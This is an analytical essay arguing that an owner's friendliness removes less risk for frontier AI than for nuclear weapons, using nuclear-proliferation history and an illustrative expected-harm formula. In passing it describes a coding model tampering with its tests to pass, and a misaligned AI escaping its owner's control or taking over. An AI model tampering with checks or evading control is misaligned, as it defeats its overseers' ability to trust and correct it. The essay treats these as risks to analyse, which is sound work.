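# Why owner friendliness matters less for frontier AI than for nuclear weapons

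## What does it mean to accept a friendly state's strategic program?

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. The United States built the first bombs in 1945. Nine states now have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that together they held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

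The main legal barrier to the further spread of nuclear weapons is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations' disarmament office, UNODA. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any other state to make them. Every other member gives up the right to acquire such weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency to check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. All members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology and promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

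Friendship plays no part in that rule. Although China was an adversary of the United States in 1968, it is in the same class as Britain because it had tested a nuclear weapon before the cutoff. In practice, however, great powers have treated some newcomers much more gently than others.

A strategic program is one that could shift the balance of power between states. Accommodation is a great power's decision to tolerate, legalise or assist another state's strategic program instead of stopping it. When an ally or partner acquires nuclear weapons with the great power's consent or help, this is usually called friendly proliferation. *Friendly Proliferation*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on interviews with 42 American experts and distinguishes two postures. In the active posture, the United States helps the ally develop its arsenal, partly to make sure that it is technically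 secure and fits American strategy. In the passive posture, the United States neither helps nor strenuously objects.

The United States has both tolerated and helped friendly states' nuclear weapons programs. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, and from 1958 the United States shared weapon designs and nuclear material with it. France tested in 1960 and received secret American technical help in the 1970s. The United States tacitly accepted Israel's arsenal, which Israel has never declared. India tested in 1974 and 1998, and between 2005 and 2008 the United States opened civil nuclear trade to it, although India stayed outside the NPT and kept its weapons. The United States also gave Pakistan aid through most of the 1980s while Pakistan was developing a bomb. Historians can dispute how much trust influenced any of these decisions.

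Owner friendliness is how far the great power trusts whoever holds a capability not to use it against the great power's interests. That trust can change. Some of the experts whom CSIS interviewed warned that a state may build a bomb because it fears that Washington will abandon it, in which case the program is a sign that the friendship is weakening. They also recalled a paradox that William Foster, then head of the American arms control agency, raised in 1965. Once an ally has its own deterrent, the United States loses much of its influence over what that ally does next. So a great power that accepts a friendly program is trusting the friend's later governments as well as the present one. Most American experts still oppose accepting such programs, though 19 of the 42 said that the outlook on it had become more positive over the past five or ten years.

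### Frontier AI, weights and misalignment

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, uses the term for highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose a severe risk to public safety. Under either definition, the models that count as frontier change over time. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University in South Korea told Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

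A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights. The developer's software feeds the model enormous quantities of text and images, repeatedly comparing its predictions of what comes next with what actually comes next and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. In later stages, the developer rewards answers and actions that human or automatic graders score highly.

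Training a frontier AI model takes specialised chips, data, electricity and people who know how to do it. For example, Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral introduced in October 2026, has one trillion weights. Mistral trained it from scratch in its own European data centres on 3,800 Nvidia GPUs, the processors that do most of the world's AI computing. The run took roughly two months (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). That is about five and a half million chip-hours.

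Running the finished model takes far less hardware than training it. The model uses only 49 billion of its trillion weights for each fragment of text, although all of them have to be in memory. At one byte per weight, the whole model is a file of about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and an organisation can run it on its own servers. A determined group running a single copy does not need the data centres required to serve millions of users at once.

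A state or firm can therefore acquire a strong model without training it. It can download open weights, which a developer has published for anyone to use, or steal private ones. It can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to reproduce its abilities. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues' point that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A state that obtains a warhead's blueprint still has to find plutonium or enriched uranium, while a state that obtains weights needs computers, which are on general sale, though the best chips are scarce and expensive.

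The other unfamiliar feature is that a developer does not write a model's aims into it directly. Training rewards results, and a model can pick up an aim that earned high scores but isn't what the developer wanted. For example, a coding model rewarded each time its program passes a set of tests may learn to write good programs, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend. A warhead can go off by accident, but it has no aims and so cannot be misaligned. Loss of control is the more serious situation in which an AI system acts against its owner's wishes and the owner cannot promptly stop it.

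### Who could be a friendly entrant

An entrant is a state, or a firm based in it, that newly develops frontier or near-frontier AI. Every plausible entrant friendly to the United States would be near the frontier, not at it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from the judgement that no middle power, meaning a state with some weight but less than the United States or China, can match either country on its own.

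France comes closest. Mistral Large 4 competes with the strongest open models and ranks among the top five models of any kind on an independent index of cybersecurity skill. Its weights were available for download by 29 October 2026, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). Mistral plans to build up to one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, according to its announcement *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*. One gigawatt is about the electrical output of a large nuclear reactor.

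South Korea is at an earlier stage and is spending public money. In 2025 its government set up a competition among domestic companies to build a national model with about 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. The leaders then pulled further ahead, and officials concluded that the competition would not close the gap. They have added a separate frontier program, due to start in March 2027. The state plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), of which 3.9 trillion is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion is for training data, and private companies are to match the state's money (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The older competition promised its two finalists 1,000 GPUs each. President Lee Jae Myung restated the 4.7 trillion figure in November (Stan, 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*). On 2 December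 the National Assembly passed a 2027 budget slightly larger overall than the government had proposed (The Korea Times, 2026, *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*).

The Korean program's stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models, a more modest goal than the word "frontier" implies. Both countries also depend on an American company for their chips, so in that sense accommodation has already begun, in what looks like ordinary trade.

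A state that builds its own model has more control than one that only has access to someone else's. A ministry in Seoul that uses an American model sends its requests to servers controlled by an American company, and the weights never leave those servers. The company can refuse a request or close the account, and Washington can order it to. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy 2026) describes such an order, which cut off foreign users in June 2026 and which the government later lifted. A state that trains its own model holds the weights, decides who gets copies and can go on to train the next one. Downloading someone else's open weights gives a state a model that nobody can take back, but not the ability to make its successor.

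Nuclear weapons involve a similar divide between having access and building. Under NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements, the United States keeps sole custody of the warheads, so its allies have a kind of access but no arsenal of their own. Park (2026) reported in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* that fear of losing foreign models sped up Seoul's effort to build its own. Fear of losing American protection similarly feeds the Korean debate about a bomb. Accommodation here concerns the states that build their own models or arsenals.

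### The argument in premises

The case for treating friendly AI entrants more warily than friendly nuclear states depends on a division between two kinds of risk. Owner-dependent risk rises or falls with the owner's intentions, and it is chiefly the risk of deliberate hostile use. Owner-independent risk would be the same under a friendly or a hostile owner with the same technology and the same safeguards. The argument then runs:

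1. When great powers accepted friendly nuclear programs, they relied on the owner's intentions.
2. Frontier AI carries large risks that do not depend on the owner's intentions. The system can escape its owner's control, thieves can copy it, commerce can spread it, and its capability can keep growing after others have accepted it.
3. So an owner's friendliness removes a smaller share of the risk from frontier AI than from nuclear weapons.
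4. So accepting some AI entrants because they are friendly is riskier than the nuclear record suggests.

The first two premises are empirical. Archives and the behaviour of governments provide evidence about premise 1. Premise 2 is partly documented and partly a forecast, since the worst harms it refers to have not happened. Steps 3 and 4 are inferences, and both need further assumptions.

Step 3 is a comparison, and premise 2 speaks only of AI. Nuclear weapons carry owner-independent risks as well. Many of the nuclear specialists in the CSIS study oppose even friendly arsenals because more of them mean more chances of accident and miscalculation. What step 3 needs is that such risks make up a larger part of the total for AI. Write D for the owner-dependent risk, I for the owner-independent risk, and f for the fraction of D that friendliness removes. The share of all risk that friendliness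 removes is then

fD / (D + I).

If f is nine-tenths in both cases, a friendly owner removes 81 percent of a nuclear program's risk when that risk is 90 parts D and 10 parts I. A friendly owner removes only 45 percent of an AI program's risk when that risk is split evenly between D and I. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good real ones, but they show that the step depends on the ratio of I to D and would fail if it were about the same for both technologies.

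Step 4 moves from the share of risk that friendliness removes to the amount that remains. In the example, 19 parts of nuclear risk and 55 parts of AI risk remain, but only because both programs are assumed to begin with 100. If the AI program had begun with 30, split evenly, friendliness would still remove only 45 percent, but the 16.5 parts left would be less than the nuclear remainder. Step 4 therefore depends on the word "large" in premise 2. Even if premise 2 holds, a program can be riskier than the nuclear record suggests and still be worth accepting, if stopping it would do more harm or if the entrant brings benefits that the calculation omits.

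The argument depends less on premise 1 than the premise's position suggests. Step 3 is about where the danger lies, and it would hold even if no great power had ever trusted anyone. The premise matters for step 4, which is about what the nuclear record is evidence of. If Washington accepted the British and Israeli bombs because it trusted their owners, and nothing terrible followed, the record seems to support trust as a safeguard. But if Washington accepted them because it could not stop them without unacceptable consequences, the record is little evidence of how well trust works, for bombs or for anything else.

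## Did nuclear acceptance really rest on trusting the owner?

In *Constructing International Politics* (1995), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that the United States has less to fear from 500 British nuclear weapons than from five North Korean ones, because the British are its friends and the North Koreans are not. He was writing against neorealism, which explains world politics by the distribution of military power. Wendt held that weapons mean little to a government until it has formed a view of who owns them. He expected even neorealists to agree with him about the British and the North Koreans, and he was probably right.

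The remark is about fear, though, and premise 1 is about acceptance. A government can trust an ally never to bomb it and still try to keep that ally from getting the bomb, as Washington did with Britain. British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb project, but in 1946 Congress made it illegal to share nuclear secrets with any foreign state, Britain included. The British built their own bomb, and the United States did not start sharing designs with them until six years after they had tested it. Toby Dalton (2026) points out in *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* that both Britain and France had to overcome American resistance.

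So premise 1 needs better evidence than Wendt's comparison. If great powers relied on trust when they accepted friendly programs, their officials should have given trust as a reason at the time, friendly states should have been treated roughly alike, and friendship should predict great-power policy better than rival explanations do.

### Israel and India

In the summer of 1969, President Richard Nixon had to decide what to do about Israel, which American officials believed had a nuclear bomb or would soon have one. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, set out the choices in a since-declassified memorandum of 19 July. He thought Israel was more likely than almost any other state to use the bomb, because few other peoples faced a real threat to their existence.

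Kissinger had other reasons for going easy on Israel. Withholding the Phantom fighter-bombers that the Israelis had already ordered was the pressure most likely to move them, but he expected an uproar at home if Nixon did so. He suggested that Washington might settle for keeping the Israeli bomb unacknowledged, since an open one could draw the Soviet Union further in on the Arab side. Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, met alone that September. Neither government has published a record of the talk, but historians infer that Meir promised not to test or declare a weapon and that Nixon promised to stop pressing her.

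CSIS likewise describes the tacit acceptance of Israel's arsenal as necessary to keep a key regional partner. That acceptance also fits a pattern described in *The End of Inhibition* (Bell et al., 2023). The United States pressed allies as well as adversaries not to build the bomb, and when that failed, it tried to limit the new arsenal or keep it out of sight. On that reading, the United States accepted an arsenal only after failing to prevent it.

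The Indian case gives premise 1 more support. In July 2005 a joint statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh called India a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology. Bush's secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, defended the deal in the Senate the following April by citing India's democracy and its record of not passing on nuclear technology. These are judgements about the owner, though she also promised energy, trade and a partnership with a rising Asian power.

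But that judgement came late, after India had tested weapons in 1998 and kept them despite American sanctions. By 2005 Washington was deciding whether to sell reactors and fuel to a state that would keep its bombs either way. Dalton recalls that India's 1974 explosion broke promises to use Canadian technology and material only for peaceful purposes. Supplier states wrote the modern export rules in response. When the United States later led the effort to exempt India from those rules, the biggest change since 1974 was how much Washington wanted from India.

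### Friends that Washington stopped

Jeffrey Taliaferro, in *Defending Frenemies*, compares how American presidents dealt with nuclear programs in Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, all American partners. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programs under American pressure, while Israel and Pakistan ended up with arsenals. Friendship cannot explain the difference, because all four had it. Taliaferro finds that every administration from Kennedy to the first Bush had the same ultimate goal of containing Soviet influence. That goal explains the treatment of Pakistan fairly well. In the 1980s Washington overlooked the Pakistani program because it wanted, and got, Pakistan's help against the Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

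Leverage explains more of the difference than trust does. Nicholas Miller, in *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), argues that American sanctions stop a nuclear program when the threat is credible and the target depends heavily on the United States for trade, aid or troops. South Korea and Taiwan both depended on it heavily. A close ally is therefore often easier to stop than a distant partner, because Washington can threaten to withdraw from the alliance. If trust had been the deciding factor, the closest allies would have been the most likely to get permission.

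Miller's history of American policy is the best evidence that the United States once treated friendly states more leniently. Until 1964, he finds, it decided case by case and seriously considered letting some allies have the bomb. China's first test in 1964 and India's in 1974 pushed it towards opposing the bomb for almost everyone, including friends. He explains the change by nuclear domino effects, in which one state's bomb makes other states more likely to seek their own. When officials thought these effects were small, they could imagine letting only a few friends have the bomb. Once they thought the effects were large, they expected a friend's bomb to lead to bombs in states they did not trust.

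Reviewers of the book accept that the change happened but dispute its causes. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews with a reply from Miller, Andrew Coe points out that the early leniency might have been resignation. Resignation requires little trust in the owner. President Eisenhower thought further proliferation inevitable and compared hopes of keeping nuclear secrets to sticking one's head in the sand. Even in late 1964, President Johnson's committee to review the policy began by asking whether anyone could stop the spread. Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, had written in 1963 that the United States could do nothing to prevent a European bomb if Europe wanted one.

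Coe also gives the Soviet Union a larger role. If the United States had armed its friends, the Soviet Union would have armed its own, and both would have lost influence over their allies without gaining much on each other. The two superpowers did better by agreeing to stop everyone else from getting the bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer, doubts that 1964 was such a sharp break, since the CIA had already predicted in a 1957 memorandum that West Germany would almost certainly follow if France built a bomb alone. He also notes that the new strictness lapsed quickly. Nixon seemed indifferent to proliferation from 1969 to 1973, which suggests that Israel benefited from a permissive president as well as its ties with the United States.

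Miller and Coe both argue that the policy hardened because of what other states would do after a friend got the bomb. Even a fully trustworthy West Germany with nuclear weapons would have alarmed Moscow and tempted Italy to seek its own. But Jayita Sarkar, one of the reviewers, asks why the Chinese and Indian tests frightened Washington in a way that the British and French tests and Israel's undeclared capability never did, which Miller's account does not settle. She suspects a divide between North and South. Officials may also have still treated owners differently depending on how much they trusted them, even when the written policy did not.

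### Friendship against military reach

In *Force or Friendship?* (2014), Matthew Kroenig tested the role of friendship by comparing two theories against the policies of the great powers from 1945 to 2000. According to political relationship theory, which is close to premise 1, states oppose the spread of the bomb to their enemies and mind less when friends acquire it. According to power-projection theory, a great power's response depends on whether it could send its forces against the new nuclear state. If it could, it will resist, because invading that state, or threatening to, would now risk a nuclear reply. If it never could, it loses little and may even help the program along.

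Kroenig found some support for both theories, but power projection did significantly better.

French and American policy towards Israel illustrates the second theory. In the late 1950s France helped Israel build its reactor at Dimona. The United States, which had a fleet in the Mediterranean and interests across the Middle East, spent much of the 1960s pressing Israel to let American inspectors into the same reactor. Both governments were on good terms with Israel. But after the Suez expedition failed in 1956, France was unlikely to use force in the region on its own, so an Israeli bomb restricted it less than it restricted the United States.

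The two theories are hard to separate fully. A government is unlikely to value being able to invade a country that it can't imagine fighting, so friendship partly determines how much its military reach is worth. The power-projection theory also predicts that Washington would oppose nearly every new nuclear state, because American forces can reach almost anywhere. That prediction fits American policy after 1964 much better than it fits the help Washington gave Britain from 1958. Still, the result counts against premise 1, because friendship was the weaker explanation in the only one of these studies that compares it with a rival explanation across several great powers.

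### Which programs states have attacked

Trust explains the use of force much better. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to attack when they expected the other side to use nuclear weapons or to act aggressively in other ways. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter states that felt threatened enough.

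In a later chapter, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann identifies two things that shape this fear: a history of violent conflict between the two states, and authoritarian rule in the state with the program. Every non-nuclear state whose program was attacked was a non-democracy. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. It had never fought a major war with Algeria and left that country alone, although Algeria may have wanted a bomb and was slow to consider normal relations. Fuhrmann calls an American strike on British facilities in the early 1950s unthinkable. The American attack on Iran's underground sites in June 2025, which came after he wrote, also fits the pattern.

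The pattern rests on few cases, however. Fuhrmann's period includes more than a dozen attacks, but they hit the programs of only four states: Nazi Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Several of the raids happened during wars that had other causes. Iraq, for instance, bombed the Iranian power plant at Bushehr as part of a campaign against Iranian industry. The drawbacks of attacking also mattered more in some individual decisions than the statistical finding suggests. President Kennedy considered attacking the Chinese program, and American officials considered attacking North Korea's in 1994. Fuhrmann thinks they held back partly because of the military consequences. India called off a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation abroad.

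More important for premise 1, a state may find another's nuclear program unacceptable even if it wouldn't attack it. The United States never considered bombing South Korea's facilities in the 1970s, but it made South Korea stop pursuing nuclear weapons. We can therefore infer from an attacker's choice of targets which owners it feared, but not how it treated the others.

### What voters expect an owner to do with the bomb

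Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks tried to isolate the effect of the owner with a survey experiment, *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013). They asked 762 adults in Britain and 1,273 in the United States whether they would support a strike on the nuclear facilities of an unnamed country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. They randomly varied whether respondents read that the country was a democracy and whether they read that it was a military ally of their own country. Because the assignment was random, a difference in the answers must come from the description or from sampling error.

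In Britain, 34.2 percent of respondents supported a strike when the target country was an autocracy and 20.9 percent when it was a democracy, a fall of 13.3 points, or almost two-fifths. In the United States, democracy reduced support by about 11.5 points. An alliance reduced it by only 5 to 6 points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance in this experiment.

The questions about expectations are more useful here than the headline figures. Telling respondents that the country was a democracy barely changed how likely they thought it was to build the bomb, but it did change how likely they thought it was to use the bomb or threaten others with it. This is the reasoning that premise 1 attributes to great powers, in which the weapon is the same and the owner's intentions make it tolerable. Respondents seem to have judged those intentions mainly by how the country was governed, and much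 less by whether it had signed an alliance.

Reluctance to start a war kept more of the British respondents from backing a strike than trust in a democracy did. Roughly two-thirds of them did not support striking even the autocracy. The experiment also measured voters' opinions about bombing, while governments decide on sanctions, exports and reactor sales with little public attention.

In 2025 Brian Rathbun, Christopher Sebastian Parker and Caleb Pomeroy argued that the word "democracy" makes Western readers picture a mostly white country, and that readers are less willing to bomb white people. If so, much of the apparent trust in democratic owners would be racial preference. They cited an earlier survey and an analysis of which words occur in similar contexts in English, and ran experiments in which some respondents learned the race of the target country's people.

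Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, replied by going back to the same data. They write the total effect of democracy on support for war as

αβ + γ.

Here α is how much the word "democracy" makes people think that a country is white, β is how much whiteness changes their support for attacking it, and γ is democracy's effect on that support through all other routes. The racial explanation requires both α and β to be nonzero, because otherwise the term αβ is zero.

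Tomz and Weeks found little sign that respondents assumed democracies were white. In the earlier survey, researchers had asked some respondents to describe the country in their own words, and none of the relevant answers mentioned skin colour. Asked directly about race, only 16 percent of respondents thought a democracy was likely to be mostly white, compared with 6 percent for a non-democracy. The results of the word analysis depended on which racial terms were used. Rathbun and his co-authors had used their own short list, with entries such as "western" and "non-western". When Tomz and Weeks used the American government's racial categories, the vocabulary of democracy was closer to the Black and Hispanic terms than to the white ones.

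The estimate of β did not support the racial explanation either. In the main experiment, telling respondents that the country was mostly white did not significantly change their support for a strike. On the survey's scale, democracy reduced support by 0.31 when the text did not mention race and by 0.25 when it did. Even if that difference were real, four-fifths of the effect would remain, and the difference was well within the range of chance.

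The reply is persuasive about these data, although Tomz and Weeks were defending their own earlier finding. It does not show that race is irrelevant. In a second, larger survey, describing the country as non-white shrank the effect of democracy, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). Tomz and Weeks also concede that respondents may make associations they neither notice nor write down, and they suggest tests to detect these. If later work finds such associations, voters will still have been judging the owner, but by a trait that does not help predict what the owner will do.

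### The argument over arming allies

The question of trust has returned because several American allies are openly discussing whether to acquire nuclear weapons. In November 2025 Moritz Graefrath and Mark Raymond argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington should encourage Canada, Germany and Japan to do so, so that these allies could do more to protect themselves and the United States would carry less of the burden. Their proposal depends on trust, since nobody suggests doing the same for a state that might use the weapons against the United States. But trust only determines which states are eligible, and the reason to arm them is that they would be useful.

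Supporters in the CSIS interviews reason similarly. They are mostly conservatives who call themselves realists, along with people who want fewer American commitments abroad, and they talk about deterring China and relieving an overstretched military. Half of the 42 experts opposed friendly proliferation, and those who knew most about nuclear weapons were the most negative. Regional and grand-strategy experts were more open to it. Thirty experts thought it highly unlikely that friendly proliferation would ever become official policy, though seven found it increasingly plausible that Washington would quietly tolerate an ally's bomb.

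The nuclear specialists fear accidents, miscalculation, Washington losing control in a crisis, and the collapse of the NPT. A friendly owner could cause any of these, so the specialists' hostility matters for premise 1.

Dalton makes the fullest case against the idea, and he begins with an argument that William Foster published in 1965. Foster thought supporters of limited proliferation implausibly assumed that the United States could choose exactly who got the bomb, and that a country with commitments all over the world could stay out of a war serious enough for nuclear weapons to matter. Dalton applies both objections to the present. If Washington tolerated a German bomb, Poland would probably want one, and Russia and China would have less reason to refuse their own friends the bomb. And if a nuclear-armed Japan fought China over disputed territory, China would plan to strike American forces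 in the region whether or not they had joined the fighting.

Trusted allies also do things that Washington doesn't want. In 1956 Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt against strong American objections, and the Soviet Union responded with a nuclear threat. The United States had to use economic pressure to make its allies withdraw. In 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, sent drones over Pyongyang, hoping that a North Korean response would give him grounds to declare martial law. None of these four governments meant the United States any harm, but either episode could have drawn it into a war. The second would have been much more dangerous if South Korea had had nuclear weapons.

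Dalton's other objection is that nuclear weapons are probably permanent, while friendships can end. The Soviet Union helped China build the bomb, but the two countries later fell out, and by 1969, Fuhrmann records, Soviet leaders were seriously considering attacking China's nuclear facilities. Pakistan was a valued American partner in the 1980s, but it later became a source of bomb technology for other states, and some American officials now worry that its new long-range missiles are meant to deter the United States. In a milder, civilian case, the United States supplied the Shah of Iran's government with a research reactor in Tehran in 1967. A revolution overthrew the Shah twelve years later, and Fuhrmann includes that reactor among the sites an attacker would probably have to destroy to set back Iran's program.

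If a friendship between two countries has a 2 percent chance of breaking down in any given year, the chance that it survives n years is 0.98 to the power n, which drops to about one-half after 34 years. The 2 percent is invented, and real friendships don't fail at a constant rate. The one between the United States and Britain has lasted far longer than 34 years. But Britain and France have had the bomb for more than 60 years, so a government that accepts a friend's arsenal today has to ask what the friendship will be like over a similar period. The f in the formula for friendliness is therefore a forecast covering decades.

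Dalton is less convincing when he claims that such exceptions would wreck the NPT. He admits that the treaty survived the American exemption for India and Chinese help for Pakistan, so he has to argue that conditions are worse now, and he may be right. Another objection is that an ally would be vulnerable while it was building its weapons. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026) call the case for selective proliferation extremely weak and say its supporters rarely distinguish between managed and unmanaged proliferation. Unmanaged proliferation could be more dangerous for the ally. Under managed proliferation, the United States would have to protect the ally for years while its rivals had strong reasons to strike first, and trusting the ally would not shorten that period.

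### How much of the premise survives

According to Premise 1, great powers relied on the owner's intentions when they accepted friendly nuclear programs. The evidence supports a weaker claim. Distrust is a good predictor of which programs states have considered bombing, and states have generally given active help with weapons to governments they regarded as friends at the time, as the United States did with Britain and France and the Soviet Union did with China. But whether Washington tolerated a program depended on what it needed from the state, how much leverage it had and how difficult or damaging stopping the program would have been. Kissinger, for example, was ready to tolerate the Israeli bomb even though he thought Israel was unusually likely to use it.

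Washington also accommodated China, which it did not trust at all. It considered destroying China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but decided against it. Four years after China's first test, the United States signed a treaty that gave China the same legal standing as Britain.

This weakens the nuclear record as evidence that trust works. None of the friendly nuclear states that Washington accepted has used a nuclear weapon against the United States, but neither have the Soviet Union, China or North Korea. Fear of retaliation could explain all of these cases. To learn whether friendliness made the friendly arsenals safer, we would need to find a harm that the distrusted owners caused and the trusted ones did not. Wendt's comparison brings to mind a direct nuclear attack on the United States, which has never happened.

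## Which risks change with the owner, and which do not?

A hostile owner's attack is only one way for a strategic program to do harm. The owner may also lose control of the system, or a hostile party may get hold of a copy. A short formula covers all three:

expected harm = c·h(owner) + (1 − c)·L + s·h(hostile)

Here c is the chance that the owner keeps control of the system over some period, such as a decade, and h is the expected harm from deliberate use, which is high for a hostile owner and low for a friendly one. L is the harm if the owner loses control, and s is the chance that a hostile party obtains a copy. Only the first of the three terms depends on who owns the system.

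The first term multiplies h by c because an owner can use a system to carry out a plan only if it obeys. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) makes this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that does practically all intellectual work much better than people. A would-be dictator can't set up a dictatorship using an AGI that pursues its own aims.

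### A worked example

Suppose h is 10 for a hostile owner and 1 for a friendly one, in arbitrary units. All numbers in the example are illustrative.

For a nuclear weapon, let c be 0.999, L be 10 and s be 0.01. These values mean that owners very rarely lose control of a warhead, an unauthorised explosion does about as much harm as a hostile owner would, and thieves hardly ever succeed. The expected harm is 9.99 + 0.01 + 0.1, or 10.1, under a hostile owner and about 1.1 under a friendly one, a reduction of 89 percent.

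For frontier AI, let c be 0.9, L be 100 and s be 0.5. The expected harm is then 9 + 10 + 5 = 24 for a hostile owner's program and 0.9 + 10 + 5 = 15.9 for a friendly owner's, so friendliness reduces the expected harm by about 34 percent.

A friendly owner reduces harm by nearly the same amount in both cases, 9.0 units for the nuclear program and 8.1 for the AI program. The reduction is a smaller share of the AI program's total harm because 15 units of that harm don't depend on the owner's goodwill, compared with about a tenth of a unit for the nuclear program.

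| Case | c | L | s | Harm, hostile owner | Harm, friendly owner | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | 0.999 | 10 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 89% |
| Frontier AI | 0.9 | 100 | 0.5 | 24.0 | 15.9 | 34% |
| AI with better security | 0.9 | 100 | 0.05 | 19.5 | 11.4 | 42% |
| AI with better control | 0.99 | 100 | 0.5 | 15.9 | 7.0 | 56% |
| AI with both | 0.99 | 100 | 0.05 | 11.4 | 2.5 | 78% |

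If c rises to 0.99 and s falls to 0.05, the share rises back to 78 percent. An owner's intentions therefore matter more as control and security improve. If a government solved both problems, its AI would be almost like nuclear weapons, where the main question is whom to trust.

In the table, a hostile owner with good control and security also has a lower expected harm (11.4) than a friendly owner with neither (15.9). That ranking depends on L, the harm from a loss of control, and reverses if L is below 50.

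Methods that make a system do what its operators want also make it more useful to operators with terrible plans. This drawback of better control is the main subject of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's paper. In the formula, raising c by 0.01 removes 0.01·(L − h) units of harm. With L at 100, that is 0.99 units under a friendly owner and 0.90 under a hostile one, so better control is worth having in both cases. But if a hostile owner could do more damage with an obedient system than the system would do by itself, better control would increase the harm under that owner.

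Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that a small group in sole control of an obedient AGI could dominate everyone else, which would put h for a hostile owner far above 10. The share of AI harm that friendliness removes depends on how L compares with h. If the two are equal, whether at 10 or at 100, and a friendly owner's h is still a tenth of a hostile owner's, that share is 54 percent. This is well above 34 percent but still far below the nuclear figure, mostly because of theft. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also doubt that any human could be trusted with so much power. If they are right, a friendly owner's h is more than a tenth of a hostile owner's, and friendliness removes less of the harm.

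### What the formula leaves out

Adding up the three terms may undercount the harm from theft, because a thief can lose control of a stolen model too. If the thief's control is no better than the owner's, the theft term in the AI case grows from 5 to 9.5, and a friendly owner reduces the harm by only 28 percent.

The formula also adds damage from theft by a second hostile party when the owner is already hostile, although a second hostile copy may add little to what the first can do. If it adds nothing, the hostile total drops from 24 to 19 while the friendly total stays at 15.9. Friendliness then lowers the total by 3.1 units instead of 8.1, or 16 percent, because a friendly owner's model still ends up in hostile hands half the time. So the absolute benefit of friendliness stays constant only if every extra hostile copy adds all the damage the formula assigns to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum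 (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, judge that AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model, so this correction could matter a good deal.

The same paper lists five catastrophic risks from AGI, and the formula covers only two of them, takeover by a misaligned system and misuse of an obedient one. The other three are preventive war, social collapse and gradual loss of control. Another state might start a war to stop the owner from getting AGI. Rapid change might weaken one institution after another until society could no longer recover. People might gradually hand over so many decisions to obedient systems that they could not take them back. The last two could happen under any owner. The risk of preventive war depends on how rivals see the owner, and a developer that Washington considers friendly may look hostile to Beijing.

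Finally, the formula gives friendly and hostile owners the same c and s, although a friendly owner may accept help with safety that a hostile one would refuse. It also keeps both numbers fixed as the system's capability grows.

### Several entrants at once

Accepting one friendly entrant makes it harder to refuse the next. If each of n entrants has a chance p of a serious failure in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one entrant fails is

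1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 2 percent, another invented number, the result is 9.6 percent a year for five entrants and 18.3 percent for ten. Over ten years, five entrants have 50 chances to fail, and the probability of at least one failure is 64 percent. Ten entrants may be a high number for the frontier, but many more groups would like to reach it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries.

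The number of owners matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons because friendliness removes a smaller share of each AI program's risk. In the worked example, one hostile nuclear state carries as much expected harm as nine friendly ones, while one hostile AI developer carries only as much as one and a half friendly ones. Admitting two friendly AI developers would therefore add more expected harm than keeping out one hostile developer would prevent.

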